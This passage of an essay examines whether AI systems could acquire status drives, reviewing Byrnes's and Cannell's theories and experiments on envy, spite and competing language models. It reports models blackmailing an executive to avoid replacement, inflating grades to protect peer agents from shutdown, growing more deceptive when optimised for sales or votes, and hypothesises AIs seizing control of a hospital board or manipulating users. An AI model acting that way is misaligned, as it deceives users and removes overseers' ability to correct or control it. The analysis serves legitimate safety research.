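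Byrnes disagrees that people want status itself. In the discussion of Tyre's essay, he imagines a boy, Bob, who wants to sit at the cool kids' table at lunch and dreams at dinner of being a movie star. An observer can describe both as status-seeking, but Bob may see no connection between them and may not even know the word "status". An innate circuit only has to mark each imagined future as desirable. In the same way, a caveman could be good at finding both meat and vegetables without having a concept of eating that covers both.

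In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes also argues that evolutionary psychologists who propose innate drives to lead or to imitate successful people are making proposals "at the wrong level". The brain learns all its concepts from scratch, so genes can't specify who counts as a leader or a successful person. He thinks they can produce something closer to a wish to be liked, which starts with encounters in person. Learning then extends the reward to similar situations, including conversations online. On this account, Tyre can't write his list because the simple signals are only the starting point, and learning extends the reward far beyond them.

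Another reader of Tyre's essay makes an argument that also counts against the idea that evolution gave people the general concept of status as a goal. He had learned that being groomed is a sign of status among some primates, but this gave him no desire to be groomed. If the idea were right, being groomed should have had at least some appeal. A defender of Tyre could answer that the goal is standing among humans, which being groomed does not raise.

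The AI researcher Jacob Cannell rejects the idea of a dedicated status drive. According to a commenter on Tyre's essay, he sees status as a proxy for "empowerment", an agent's influence over the future. On this view, any good general learner would want empowerment as an instrumental goal, and would come to want status as people come to want money. This would explain why the desire for status has survived so many changes in culture, since influence has always been useful.

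Byrnes accepts that everyone has this kind of reason to seek status, but thinks that genes also build in a drive for it, which is stronger in some people than in others. Cannell's view doesn't easily explain people who work hard for the respect of a tiny circle of hobbyists and gain no wider influence from it. It better explains someone who spends hundreds of hours strengthening a character in a single-player video game. Nobody is watching, so approval doesn't explain much, but the player's power within the game keeps growing.

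### Predictions for an AI with only the simpler rewards

Suppose designers build a brain-like AGI with curiosity, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, but leave out the drive to feel feared and add no reward for rank.

On Byrnes's account, the AI would want the people who matter to it to like it, and it could make elaborate plans to achieve this. It would seem to seek prestige as long as approval and standing went together. But Byrnes notes that they don't always go together, and mentions that people might become addicted to flattering digital friends. An AI might likewise prefer a thousand chatbots that praised it to one user who was hard to please. It would then stop competing for human admiration, but it would no longer be useful.

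Tyre's essay leaves open how evolution connected motivation to the concept of status, and its prediction depends on the answer. If the simpler rewards were enough to make that connection, the AI would form a general concept of status and pursue it in situations its designers didn't anticipate. Flattery from chatbots would not satisfy it, because they can't give it real status. If evolution needed something more, the AI would lack it and might enjoy praise without organising its plans around status.

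If Cannell is right, the choice of social rewards matters much less. The AI would seek standing wherever it brought influence, even if the designers had left out Approval Reward as well. It would prefer admiration to fear only if admiration worked better. It would lose interest in its reputation once it had a more direct source of power, such as control of the company's servers.

| View | If flattering chatbots are available | If high standing brings no influence |
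|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: people want approval | The AI may settle for flattery | It still wants approval |
| Tyre: people want status itself | It keeps seeking real standing, if the simpler rewards are enough to create that goal | It still wants standing, on the same condition |
| Cannell: people want influence | It ignores the flattery | It loses interest |

These predictions would be hard to tell apart in ordinary use because an AI that impresses its users usually gains approval, standing and influence at the same time.

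## Experiments with trained agents and language models

Experimenters can decide what goes into an artificial agent's reward function, which they can't do with a person or a mouse. In principle, they could therefore test status drives directly by rewarding one agent for status, not rewarding another for it, and keeping everything else the same. Experiments so far have only come close to this. One gave simple game-playing agents rewards that depended on what others earned. More recent ones put language models into competition, usually by telling them they were competing.

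### Agents that mind being behind or ahead

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five agents at DeepMind. They used a reward that economists had devised to explain why people care about fairness. An agent earns points and then loses some of them for every gap between itself and the others:

reward = own points − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − g × (average amount by which others are behind)

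The first average counts rivals who aren't ahead as zero, and the second counts rivals who aren't behind as zero. Hughes and colleagues describe the two penalties as simple models of envy and guilt. (They write the guilt weight g as β, but it is unrelated to the comparison weight.) They got their best results with α at 5 and g at 0.05, which weighted being behind a hundred times as heavily as being ahead.

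Suppose an agent has 4 points and the other four agents have 6, 6, 4 and 2. Two of them are ahead by 2 points each, which averages to 1 over the four, and one is behind by 2, which averages to 0.5. Weighting the first average by 5 and the second by 0.05 gives the agent a reward of 4 − 5 − 0.025, or about −1. Its reward would have been higher, at 0, if nobody had collected any points.

The envy penalty is half of a status drive, because it gives an agent a reason to catch up with others but not to pull ahead. The guilt penalty works against a status drive by lowering the agent's reward when it is ahead. A designer could turn this fairness motive into a status drive by making g negative, so that being ahead raises the reward instead. With α at 1 and g at −1, the reward becomes twice the agent's own points minus the others' average, which produces the same choices as the comparison formula with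 a weight of 0.5.

The agents played two games in which they collected apples. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Each agent does best by grabbing apples, but if they all do so, the apples run out. Agents could also fine one another by firing a beam. Since agents collect apples at different times, Hughes and colleagues let every agent see a running total of each player's apples, with older apples counting for less.

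Agents rewarded only for their own apples did badly in both games. In Harvest, envy helped a great deal, even when only one of the five agents had it, while guilt helped a little when all five agents had it. In Cleanup, guilt raised the group's harvest but envy did not.

Hughes and colleagues explain the Harvest result by timing. An agent that strips a patch gains at once but harms the group much later, and learning systems are bad at connecting an action with a distant result. An envious agent loses reward as soon as another agent earns more than it does, so it fines the offender immediately. In Cleanup, fining a free-rider doesn't clear any waste, which may be why envy was less useful there.

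A motive close to rivalry thus made a group better off, but the result depended on how the leading agents got ahead. In Harvest, an agent usually gets ahead by overharvesting, so the fines fall on the agents doing the damage. The formula doesn't account for how a rival got its points. Among the ranked assistants, the top-ranked one might write the best answers, and an envious assistant would have the same reason to attack it.

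Of these experiments, the one by Hughes and colleagues comes closest to engineering a status drive. They wrote a comparison with other agents' rewards into the reward function, then compared the results with those of agents that lacked it. But their agents could do little more than walk around and fire a beam. They could not deceive anyone or plan a campaign against a rival, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a capable agent would do with the same motive.

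### Hierarchies without a status reward

*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum and colleagues, 2024) reports that trained agents formed dominance hierarchies even though nothing in their rewards referred to rank or status.

In a simple example, two agents repeatedly meet over a piece of food worth 4 points. If they fight, each loses 3 points, and the stronger one wins the food four times out of five. The weaker agent would gain an average of 0.8 points per fight but lose 3, so it learns to walk away. The stronger agent then gets the food without a fight. An observer would see one agent always give way to the other, though both care only about food.

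A hierarchy among AI systems is therefore poor evidence that any of them has a status drive. A better test is to take away the benefit, here the food, and see whether the agents still try to make each other back down.

### Training that selects for spite

Training could also produce a motive to harm others. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if it wants to frustrate what others want as an end in itself, at least under some conditions. They worry about spite because a spiteful agent values the other side's losses, so it loses less from a fight that destroys both sides' resources. They list an excessive concern for honor or status as a separate motive that could make conflict more likely.

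Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might select for spite. The most direct is selection on relative success, which rewards an agent for lowering its rivals' scores, as in the evolutionary models of small populations. They add that an agent that has done well by harming others in thousands of training games may come to value the harm itself.

An agent that wants to be first could behave the same way as a spiteful agent throughout training. The two would behave differently later if the developers used them for a job with no ranking, because only the spiteful agent would have a reason to harm a colleague whose failure didn't improve its position.

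Spite can also benefit an agent when nobody ranks the agents, because it makes the agent's threats believable. Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow bridge. If both give way, each gets 3 points. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, they collide and both get 0. A robot that cares only about its own points will give way to one that is sure to drive on, since 1 is better than 0. A robot with a comparison weight β above 0.25 would rather collide, because it values giving way at 1 − 4β, which is less than 0. If other robots know this, they let it pass and it collects 4 points every time. Training that rewards each robot only for its own points could therefore still favour the spiteful one.

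Spiteful robots have this advantage only while they are rare, since two of them collide whenever they meet. They also have it only if the other robots can recognise them. Macé and colleagues expect this kind of selection in games like Chicken, where one player's toughness makes it sensible for the other to back down.

An agent could also learn spite by imitating people, who sometimes retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. Macé and colleagues mention evidence that people aren't consciously thinking about deterrence when they decide how to take revenge. They note that human negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict, so a system that learns from their decisions could learn the same mistake.

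The fourth way is poor generalisation from training. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. No agent betrays another during training, so none carries out the punishment, and training never makes it milder. After deployment, one accidental betrayal could set off a response far out of proportion to it. Tests that resembled the training would not reveal the problem.

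How developers organise a contest affects how much spite it rewards. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* raises the question of what to do with the results of round-robin tournaments, in which every strategy plays every other. It mentions the most famous ones, Robert Axelrod's contests in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which identified tit for tat as a good strategy. Tit for tat cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move. It never betrays an opponent more often than the opponent betrays it, so it never finishes a match ahead, but it does well overall by earning a decent score against nearly everyone. A developer who kept only strategies that beat their opponents head to head would discard it.

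Macé and colleagues present an argument but no experiments. They find it very unclear at present how an AI's goals would relate to features of its training when the attempt to give it the intended goals has failed. They suggest the goals might depend on whichever habits the system happened to form early on, or only on the scoring rule and the general tendencies of neural networks, regardless of the order of learning. They say their case would be weaker if networks trained extensively in games against others never developed motives that depend on whether those others get what they want.

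### Language models trained to win an audience

Competition can affect what language models learn even when developers don't rank the models against one another. A company might train a model on the advertisements that sold best, or a campaign might train one on the speeches that won the most votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models for success in three simulated settings of this kind and measured what else changed.

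| Setting | Gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These effects appeared even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. The gains were small compared with the growth in dishonesty, especially on social media, where disinformation almost tripled. But relative increases can make changes in rare behaviour look larger than they are. If 1 post in 100 contained disinformation at the start, fewer than 3 in 100 would contain it afterwards.

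El and Zou's models competed for approval, as people do when they seek prestige. The simulated audiences rewarded whatever persuaded them, including some false claims. This supports the worry about the merchants and the ranked assistants, that competing for admiration improves behaviour only as far as the audience can check the competitors' claims.

The results don't show that any model came to want admiration, or to want more of it than its rivals. A model may only have learned that exaggeration sells, without caring about its competitors. One way to find out would be to give the trained model an audience but no competitors. It would keep exaggerating if it had learned a way of writing, but would have less reason to if it had learned to want a lead over rivals.

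Of the experiments on language models, El and Zou's still comes closest to an engineered drive, because it changed the models themselves and the change persisted despite an instruction to the contrary. Experiments that create rivalry through a prompt can't show that kind of persistence.

### Debaters under threat of elimination

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, tested how a threat affects models that are supposed to solve a problem together. Four leading models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, discussed a task over several rounds, each making a proposal after reading all the earlier ones. In the ordinary version, they simply debated. In the competitive version, the prompt told each model that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". It also told them that their first priority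 was to complete the task.

Another language model then scored every answer for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery, and Ma and colleagues combined the scores into a measure of over-competition. Some debates also had a fair judge, an extra model that commented on the quality of the proposals after each round.

| Task | Ordinary debate | With the threat | With the threat and a fair judge |
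|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a factual answer | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Planning research on an open question | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Writing a persuasive essay | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat raised the score on every task. Most of the increase came from boasting, followed by inflammatory language and personal attacks. The increase was much larger on the two tasks without a correct answer. A model gains little by boasting about a wrong factual answer because the answer can be checked, but an essay has no answer key.

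The work also got worse. Accuracy on the factual questions fell from 24% to 20%. The factual reliability of the research plans fell from 0.28 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of the essays fell from 0.50 to 0.26. The fair judge reduced the boasting, but accuracy on the factual questions dropped to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge may have made the models agree too early and discouraged the guesses that a hard search requires.

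Having the models vote on which proposal was worst also helped to restrain them. But as the rounds went on and models dropped out, those remaining increasingly gave opponents bad evaluations to protect themselves. This is a mild form of the sabotage in the ranking experiments with students, and it arose from a procedure meant to improve quality. Raising the number of debaters from four to ten made little difference to how competitive they were. The formal models predict that large groups discourage attacks on a single rival, but a boast works against every rival at once.

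The experiment shows that a few sentences can make capable models less honest and less useful. However, the prompt gave the models a reason to win that had nothing to do with standing, so the experiment doesn't test for a status drive. A model that followed its instructions and took the threat seriously would treat victory as an instrumental goal. The threat also combined several elements, including a single winner, a lost reward and removal, so the results don't show whether a ranking without any penalty would have had the same effect.

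After each debate, Ma and colleagues gave the models a questionnaire, telling each model once that it had won and once that it had lost, regardless of the actual result. When told that it had won, Grok 4 attributed its excessive competitiveness to itself 70.2% of the time and to the rules 3.5% of the time. When told that it had lost the same debates, it blamed itself 12.3% of the time and the rules 87.7% of the time. Grok 4's answers look like what a winner or loser would typically say, so they are weak evidence about why it competed. By contrast, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always blamed themselves when told that they had lost.

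### Choosing between points and a lead

A prompt that contains no threats comes closer to measuring what a model prefers. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy and colleagues gave eight models a list of options, each with points for the model and points for a peer. The model chose once, then learned whether it was ahead of the peer or behind and could change its choice. Finally, it saw the peer's choice and could change its own again. The researchers made up the peer's choice, and no second model was playing.

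They used three lists. In one of them, the comparison formula makes a clear prediction for every level of concern about the peer:

| Option | Model's points | Peer's points | Model's lead | Best option if the comparison weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | above 0.75 |

A model that maximized only its own points would choose A. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B, which loses the model 1 point and the peer 6. Llama 4 Maverick moved from moderate options to ones that hurt the peer badly, even when this lowered its own score. In another list, where the options differed slightly, Qwen3-30B gave up 4 points to lower the peer's score after the peer made an aggressive move.

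Choosing B is hard to interpret. An agent that dislikes being behind, like the envious agents in Harvest, would choose B to avoid A, even if it had no wish to be far ahead. The models' explanations don't make their motives clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defended B partly because both sides gained points, though A would have given both more. GPT-5-mini chose B over A because the peer would gain more than it did under A, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues list this among their examples of reasoning without envy.

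Choosing C or D is stronger evidence of a desire for status, because the model is already ahead with B and has to give up some of its own payoff to extend its lead. Llama 4 Maverick's choices are therefore the best evidence in the study for something like a status drive. Retaliation could explain some of these choices, since the models made their last choice after seeing what the peer had done.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues say that their "self-first" score measures how far a model puts its own points first, but the formula gives a higher score to a model that gives up more of its own points. When they report that self-interest rose from one list to the next, the models were sacrificing more. They also describe Mistral Small as cooperative for reliably choosing B in one list, but say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which made the same choice there, were maximising their relative advantage.

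Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure envy in people. Average ratings on one of them ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 on a 1-to-7 scale. Asked in one item whether it found it hard to bear that GPT-5-mini was more intelligent, Gemini 2.0 Flash called this "infuriating" and proposed looking for weaknesses to exploit. But the question had already described the feeling, and a model trained on human writing can predict how an envious person would continue.

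The answers also changed with the setting. Models mostly gave neutral answers to the hostile items when the questions were about a workplace, and gave more hostile answers when the questions had no setting. Gemini 2.0 Flash was very hostile when a rival outdid it, but it was the most modest of the eight models when asked to compare itself with an imaginary sibling. A person with a strong wish to be superior would probably show it in both situations.

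### Senior and junior labels

Status also affects who listens to whom. Barkett studied this by adapting a 1972 experiment in which airmen judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white, saw their partner's answer and could change their own. Some believed their partner was an officer. Barkett replaced the airmen with pairs of language models and the rectangles with film reviews. Each model rated how positive a review was from 0 to 1, saw its partner's rating and could revise its own. A model counted as deferring if its rating moved more than 0.01 towards its partner's.

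Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and others paired it with GPT-3.5-turbo, which is older and weaker. Prompts described one partner as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee, gave both the same standing, or gave no labels.

| Pair | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy | Senior, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
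| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

The labels had a large effect when both agents were copies of the same model. When the models differed, GPT-4.1-nano deferred much less if the prompt made it the senior partner, but GPT-3.5-turbo deferred about three quarters of the time whatever its title. Barkett concludes that differences in ability outweigh labels, and suggests that the models implicitly sense which of them is better.

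The results don't fully support that conclusion. With equal labels, the stronger model deferred almost as often as the weaker one, which doesn't look like a ranking by ability. The prompts printed in the thesis don't tell either model which model its partner is, and a model can learn little about its partner's ability from one rating of one review. The high rates in the mixed pairs also have a simpler explanation. A model can defer only if its partner's first rating differs from its own, and two copies of the same model probably agree more often than two different models do, so the mixed pairs had more chances to defer.

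An earlier pilot gives more evidence about why the labels worked. Barkett gave the models credentials, such as education and years of experience, without saying who was in charge. The gap in deference was only 6 percentage points, small enough to be chance. The 35-point gap appeared when Barkett stated in the prompt whose judgment took precedence. Barkett interprets this to mean that the models were following an instruction about how to weigh two opinions, rather than responding to social cues, as the airmen had.

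The models could do nothing to win or keep the senior role, so the experiment couldn't show whether any of them wanted it. A later experiment could test this by letting the junior model give up some accuracy in exchange for the senior title and no other benefit. The results matter more for designing teams of AI agents than for understanding status drives, since a model that believes it is in charge may ignore a partner that is right.

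The thesis has other limits. Its methods section reports 50 trials per condition, but its results section reports about 500. The models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of the 1972 experiment. Both models came from OpenAI, and neither was among the most capable even when Barkett tested them.

### Trained motives and prompted roles

A prompt affects one conversation, whereas training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior in every conversation. A model that boasts because its instructions describe a contest may only be playing a role, but if it had learned from training to want to be ahead of others, it would bring that motive to conversations in which nobody mentioned a contest.

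Two of the studies included a control. Ma and colleagues ran the same debate without the threat, and most of the competitive behaviour disappeared. Barkett gave two copies equal standing, and the gap in deference fell from 35 points to less than 2. In both cases the wording of the prompt caused most of the effect. Ramamoorthy and colleagues' game has no comparable control, because the model always sees the peer's points. Rivalry can also fade without a change to the prompt. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, describe a simulation in which agents began as zero-sum competitors and gradually learned to cooperate.

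A model that plays a ruthless competitor whenever it sees a scoreboard or a rival could still cause nearly as much trouble as a model with a status drive, because many of the places where companies use AI agents contain one or the other. This readiness to play the part comes from training and varies between models. Under the same threat, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most competitive of the ten models Ma and colleagues tested, and ChatGPT-4o was the least.

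The models in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for later ones, though the designs carry over better. An experimenter could use the kind of engineered rewards in Hughes and colleagues' study to train two copies of one language model on the same tasks. One copy's reward would be its own score, and the other's would be its own score minus half of a rival's, which is the comparison formula with a weight of 0.5.

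The experimenter could then give both copies ordinary work alongside another agent, without showing any scores, and let them damage that agent's work by sacrificing some of their own. The formula predicts that the second copy will do so whenever the damage is more than twice what it sacrifices, and that the first never will. If the second copy did damage only when a score was shown, it would have learned how to behave in ranked contests, and its developers could avoid the harm by keeping it out of them.

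## Whether a status drive would set an AI against humans, other AIs or its own copies

Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, argued in a tweet that people will keep setting the agenda even when AI systems are more intelligent than they are. He thinks the wish to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. Humans have it because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, and chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have similar drives. LeCun says orangutans, which are clever but aren't a social species, lack the drive. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and most of those staff don't want to replace them. LeCun expects engineers to design AI to be like those staff.

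### Control without a wish to dominate

The main reply is that an AI may seek control as an instrumental goal. Suppose an AI has the task of running a factory as cheaply as possible, and its managers want to switch it off for a week. It can't cut costs while it is off, so it has a reason to stop them even if it doesn't care about status. Almost any goal gives an agent a similar reason, so the orangutan example doesn't resolve the worry.

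Critics also question LeCun's comparison with loyal staff, because dictators often start out as trusted deputies. An AI that wanted more control might get it most easily by being useful, since people would then willingly let it make more decisions. It would behave like a loyal staff member until it no longer needed anyone's trust.

LeCun is probably right that good reasoning alone doesn't make a system want to outrank people. The reply to him doesn't depend on denying this, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. His claim that engineers will build AI that acts like a helpful staff member is weaker, because he doesn't explain how they would do it.

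LeCun's argument doesn't cover an AI that already has a status drive. He reasons that AIs won't want to dominate because they didn't evolve in hierarchical groups. But an AI may get the drive without that history if designers copy human social instincts or score it against rivals. LeCun's own examples, chimpanzees and wolves, fight over rank, so such an AI might too. A status drive would also give an AI another instrumental reason to seek control, because power helps an agent gain and keep status. Byrnes thinks that in people the desire for power grows out of the drive for status.

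### Whether humans belong to the group

An AI with a drive modelled on human instincts would have to work out whether people are among those it compares itself with. Byrnes raised this problem in an online debate about AIs that grow up together in a simulated world. He supposes that they have similar power and gain by cooperating, so they develop some kind of social instincts towards one another. If developers then used the same reward function to train an AI among humans, it might treat people as members of its own group, as outsiders, or as things to which social instincts don't apply. Byrnes thinks nobody can say in advance which it would be.

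The researcher he was debating was less worried. He argued that if the simulated worlds contained realistic humans, it would be strange for the AI not to recognise real ones, since people so easily see minds in animals and even in objects. But recognising a creature doesn't determine how one treats it. Byrnes points out that people sometimes relate to animals through their social instincts and sometimes don't, as on factory farms. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he adds that people constantly decide, mostly without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, based largely on which feels better.

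An AI that saw humans as members of its group would care what they thought of it, but it would also have a reason to outrank them. If it saw them as a rival group, it might come to enjoy their setbacks, as people sometimes enjoy an enemy's. An AI that saw them as neither wouldn't compete with them, but it could still harm them, as a builder harms ants when he clears a plot of land.

Designers could influence whom an AI with a status drive competes against. Byrnes suggests giving an AI detectors for human faces and speech, similar to those he believes people are born with, and tuning them to people rather than animals. This would help determine whose feelings affect the AI, but not whether the AI minds having lower status than those people.

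### Humans as rivals

If an AI counts humans as rivals, it wants a place above them or a larger say than theirs. Whether it still gains from harming them once it is well ahead depends on how its drive works. Suppose the company adds a human researcher to the ranking of its five assistants, and she scores 60 while the lowest assistant scores 70. An assistant that cares only about its place gains nothing by harming her, because it already ranks above her. But if she loses 10 points, the average score of each assistant's five rivals falls by 2, so an assistant with a comparison weight of 0.5 sees its reward rise by 1. An AI of this second kind could keep wanting to widen its lead over people long after they had stopped competing with it.

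A contest over decisions is harder to avoid. Suppose a hospital board gives an AI 30% of the say over its budget and the AI wants 60%. The board's share would have to fall from 70% to 40%, however well the hospital did. LeCun defines the "apex species" as the one that sets the overall agenda, and he expects people to keep that role. An AI that wanted influence for its own sake would want the same role.

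An AI that pursued dominance would make it hard for the board to refuse. It might threaten to stop work, or arrange the schedules and records so that nobody else could manage them. The second method needs no threat, because the board would know what would happen if the AI stopped.

If the AI sought prestige, it would win influence by being right, until the board deferred to it out of respect. That is much better for patients, but the board could end up with just as little say. The important difference is that a board that defers because the AI gives good advice can take back its say when the advice gets worse, provided it still has members who can tell.

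An AI that wanted to be admired more than the hospital's doctors were could also do harm by failing to act. If it noticed a doctor's mistake, it could correct the mistake quietly or wait until the patient got worse and then step in. Waiting would win it more credit, and its records would show only that it had found the error.

### Models that learn of their replacement

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested how models would act when facing replacement. In the best-known scenario, a model handling email for a fictional company learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it with another system. Models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes such behaviour as an escalation to blackmail and espionage by models with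 greater autonomy.

Blackmail is a dominance strategy, but a status drive isn't needed to explain the model's behaviour. A model with a task can't finish it once replaced, so it has the same reason to resist as the factory AI. It may also have been continuing a familiar kind of story, in which a character who discovers a secret at the right moment uses it.

The test also doesn't separate losing a position from ceasing to operate. A better test for a status drive would let the model keep its task, tools and influence over the outcome, but give another system the title of lead assistant. A model that only wanted to do its work would have no reason to object. If the model threatened somebody over the title, a status drive would be a much better explanation.

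Anthropic has since reported far lower rates of blackmail for its newer models. This is encouraging, although a model may behave better in a famous test than in a situation it doesn't recognise. Later experiments by other researchers tested what newer models choose to do when another agent faces shutdown.

### Humans as the audience

Unlike a rival, an AI that wants human admiration needs humans, so it gains nothing by getting rid of its admirers. Frightening people wouldn't win their admiration either. Such an AI therefore has much more to gain from prestige than from dominance, as the two-route theory would suggest, and it may spend most of its effort on being useful.

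But an AI that wants status could also change its audience. Byrnes's 2026 notes present the problem as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist describes a superintelligent AI that wants people to admire it. It would brainwash humans into "adoring fans" and then alter their brains so that they could feel far more admiration than any human can now. It would do this without having rivals or wishing to hurt anyone, because making people easier to impress is a more effective way to get admiration than impressing them.

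The optimist in the dialogue answers that people want others' approval but also take pride in being a certain kind of person. They may ask themselves what a fictional character or a religious figure would think of them, and nobody tries to brainwash a fictional character into liking them. Byrnes gives his own honesty as an example. At first he attributes it to the image of getting caught and feeling ashamed, which comes to him whenever he is tempted to lie. He then notices that he is reluctant to lie even to people who wouldn't mind, and that he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he mainly cares about being honest and correct.

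An AI far more powerful than anyone around it might never have to fear getting caught, so a wish for approval that depended on that fear would stop restraining it. Byrnes thinks the right kind of pride could persist despite this imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquired it in a certain way.

The scenario of the adoring fans requires only that an AI want admiration, not that it want to be ahead of anyone. An AI that wanted people to admire it more than anyone else would be worse, because it would gain whenever they thought less of their friends, teachers or doctors. In private conversations, it could make true remarks to a user about how those people had let him down. He might come to feel that only the AI understood him, and by then he would have fewer people to ask whether that was true.

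The effect of a status drive also depends heavily on whose approval the AI wants. Byrnes notes that designers could use video classifiers to choose which people an AI admires and seeks approval from. The AI would then care about other people's opinions only as far as the chosen people did. If those people were its developers, it might mislead many users to produce figures that pleased a few managers.

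### Other AIs as rivals for approval

Competition between AIs that want the same people's approval is closest to zero-sum when someone has to choose one of them. A user with one question will probably ask only one assistant, and a company may keep only the model its customers prefer.

An AI would gain little by trying to dominate other AIs unless they could damage each other, for instance through shared files or computers. An AI that wants prestige could seek it by giving better answers, but also by flattering users and disparaging other AIs. If a user asks one such assistant to check another's work, the checker is also a competitor. Honest criticism would help both the user and the critic, so this rivalry can be useful, but a user who doesn't understand the subject can't easily tell honest criticism from dishonest criticism.

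People may also suffer if AIs don't compete. The five ranked assistants could agree to put less effort into their answers, since their places would stay the same. If the fifth assistant cared only about rank, it would accept this as long as nobody overtook it. A status drive makes such an agreement harder to keep, because any assistant can gain a place by working slightly harder than agreed.

The envy-like choices that some language models made in the points game are still the clearest case of behaviour better explained by a wish to be ahead than by other motives. Models in the peer-review experiments also sabotaged rivals, but success there gave them access to something, which is enough to explain the sabotage.

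### Judging another agent's work

In 2026, Potter and colleagues gave language models tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another AI agent's shutdown. A model had to grade the agent's work or sort the files on a server that held the agent's weights. Some models inflated the grades or otherwise interfered to protect the agent.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, repeated the main experiments with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran each combination 50 times. Each model had a record of its past collaboration with the other agent, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The models favoured the other agent even when the record was bad, and more so when it was good. In most scenarios the effect had the same direction as in the original study, but its size was less consistent, and the results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original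 ones by more than 20 percentage points.

A rival for approval would have done the opposite, since it could have got rid of the other agent by grading it honestly. In the replication, the researchers also tested whether the models were loyal to AIs in particular by replacing the AI agent with a human employee who would lose the job after a low score, and keeping everything else the same. Across four models, protection for humans and AIs did not differ significantly. So the models probably had something like a general reluctance to cause another's downfall, although the experiments didn't investigate the cause.

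In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it had recognised the conflict with its instructions and justified its choice, according to another language model that classified its written reasoning. Within the Qwen3.5 series, smaller models generally protected other models more often than larger ones did, though the trend was uneven.

The experiments don't test for a status drive, because the judging model gained nothing if the other agent failed. An experimenter could test for one by telling the judge that it ranked second and the other agent ranked first. If the judge then stopped protecting the other agent, the most likely explanations would be that it wanted first place or believed first place brought some benefit. Also telling the judge that the ranking had no consequences would weaken the second explanation.

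### Social networks of AI agents

Moltbook, a website like Reddit that launched in January 2026, offers a larger but much less controlled setting. AI agents post, comment and vote there, while humans can only watch. Agents collect "karma" when others upvote their posts. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a leaderboard based on karma and a homepage that claimed more than 2.8 million agents. Their owners use most of these agents mainly for other work, such as personal assistance or coding.

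Some agents appear to want status. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks agents by how often they connect others who have no direct link. An agent called KingMolt, whose profile reads "The King of Moltbook", ranks ninth. Another agent's profile says it is "speedrunning" karma, or collecting it as fast as possible. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a network analysis of Moltbook, found that a hierarchy emerged quickly and that agents with attention tended to attract more of it.

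None of this requires a status drive. Popular agents could attract more attention because a list of popular posts makes them more visible, and agents can comment on what they see without caring who ranks highest. The profiles are weak evidence too. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that human owners can configure their agents through text files, which the site can't read. The owner of KingMolt may have chosen the name as a joke. Even if the agent chose it, it had read enough human writing to imitate the names people use on such sites.

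Owners also affected what the agents posted. Shortly after the launch, posts in which agents declared hostility towards humanity went viral around the world. Li (2026) found that people were behind most of these viral stories. The software that runs the agents wakes them at regular intervals, so an agent acting on its own posts at a steady rhythm, which human prompting disrupts. Li measured this rhythm in a dataset of 91,792 posts and compared the results with other signs, such as who owned the accounts. Because most of the viral stories came from people, they are weak evidence that AIs see humans as a rival group.

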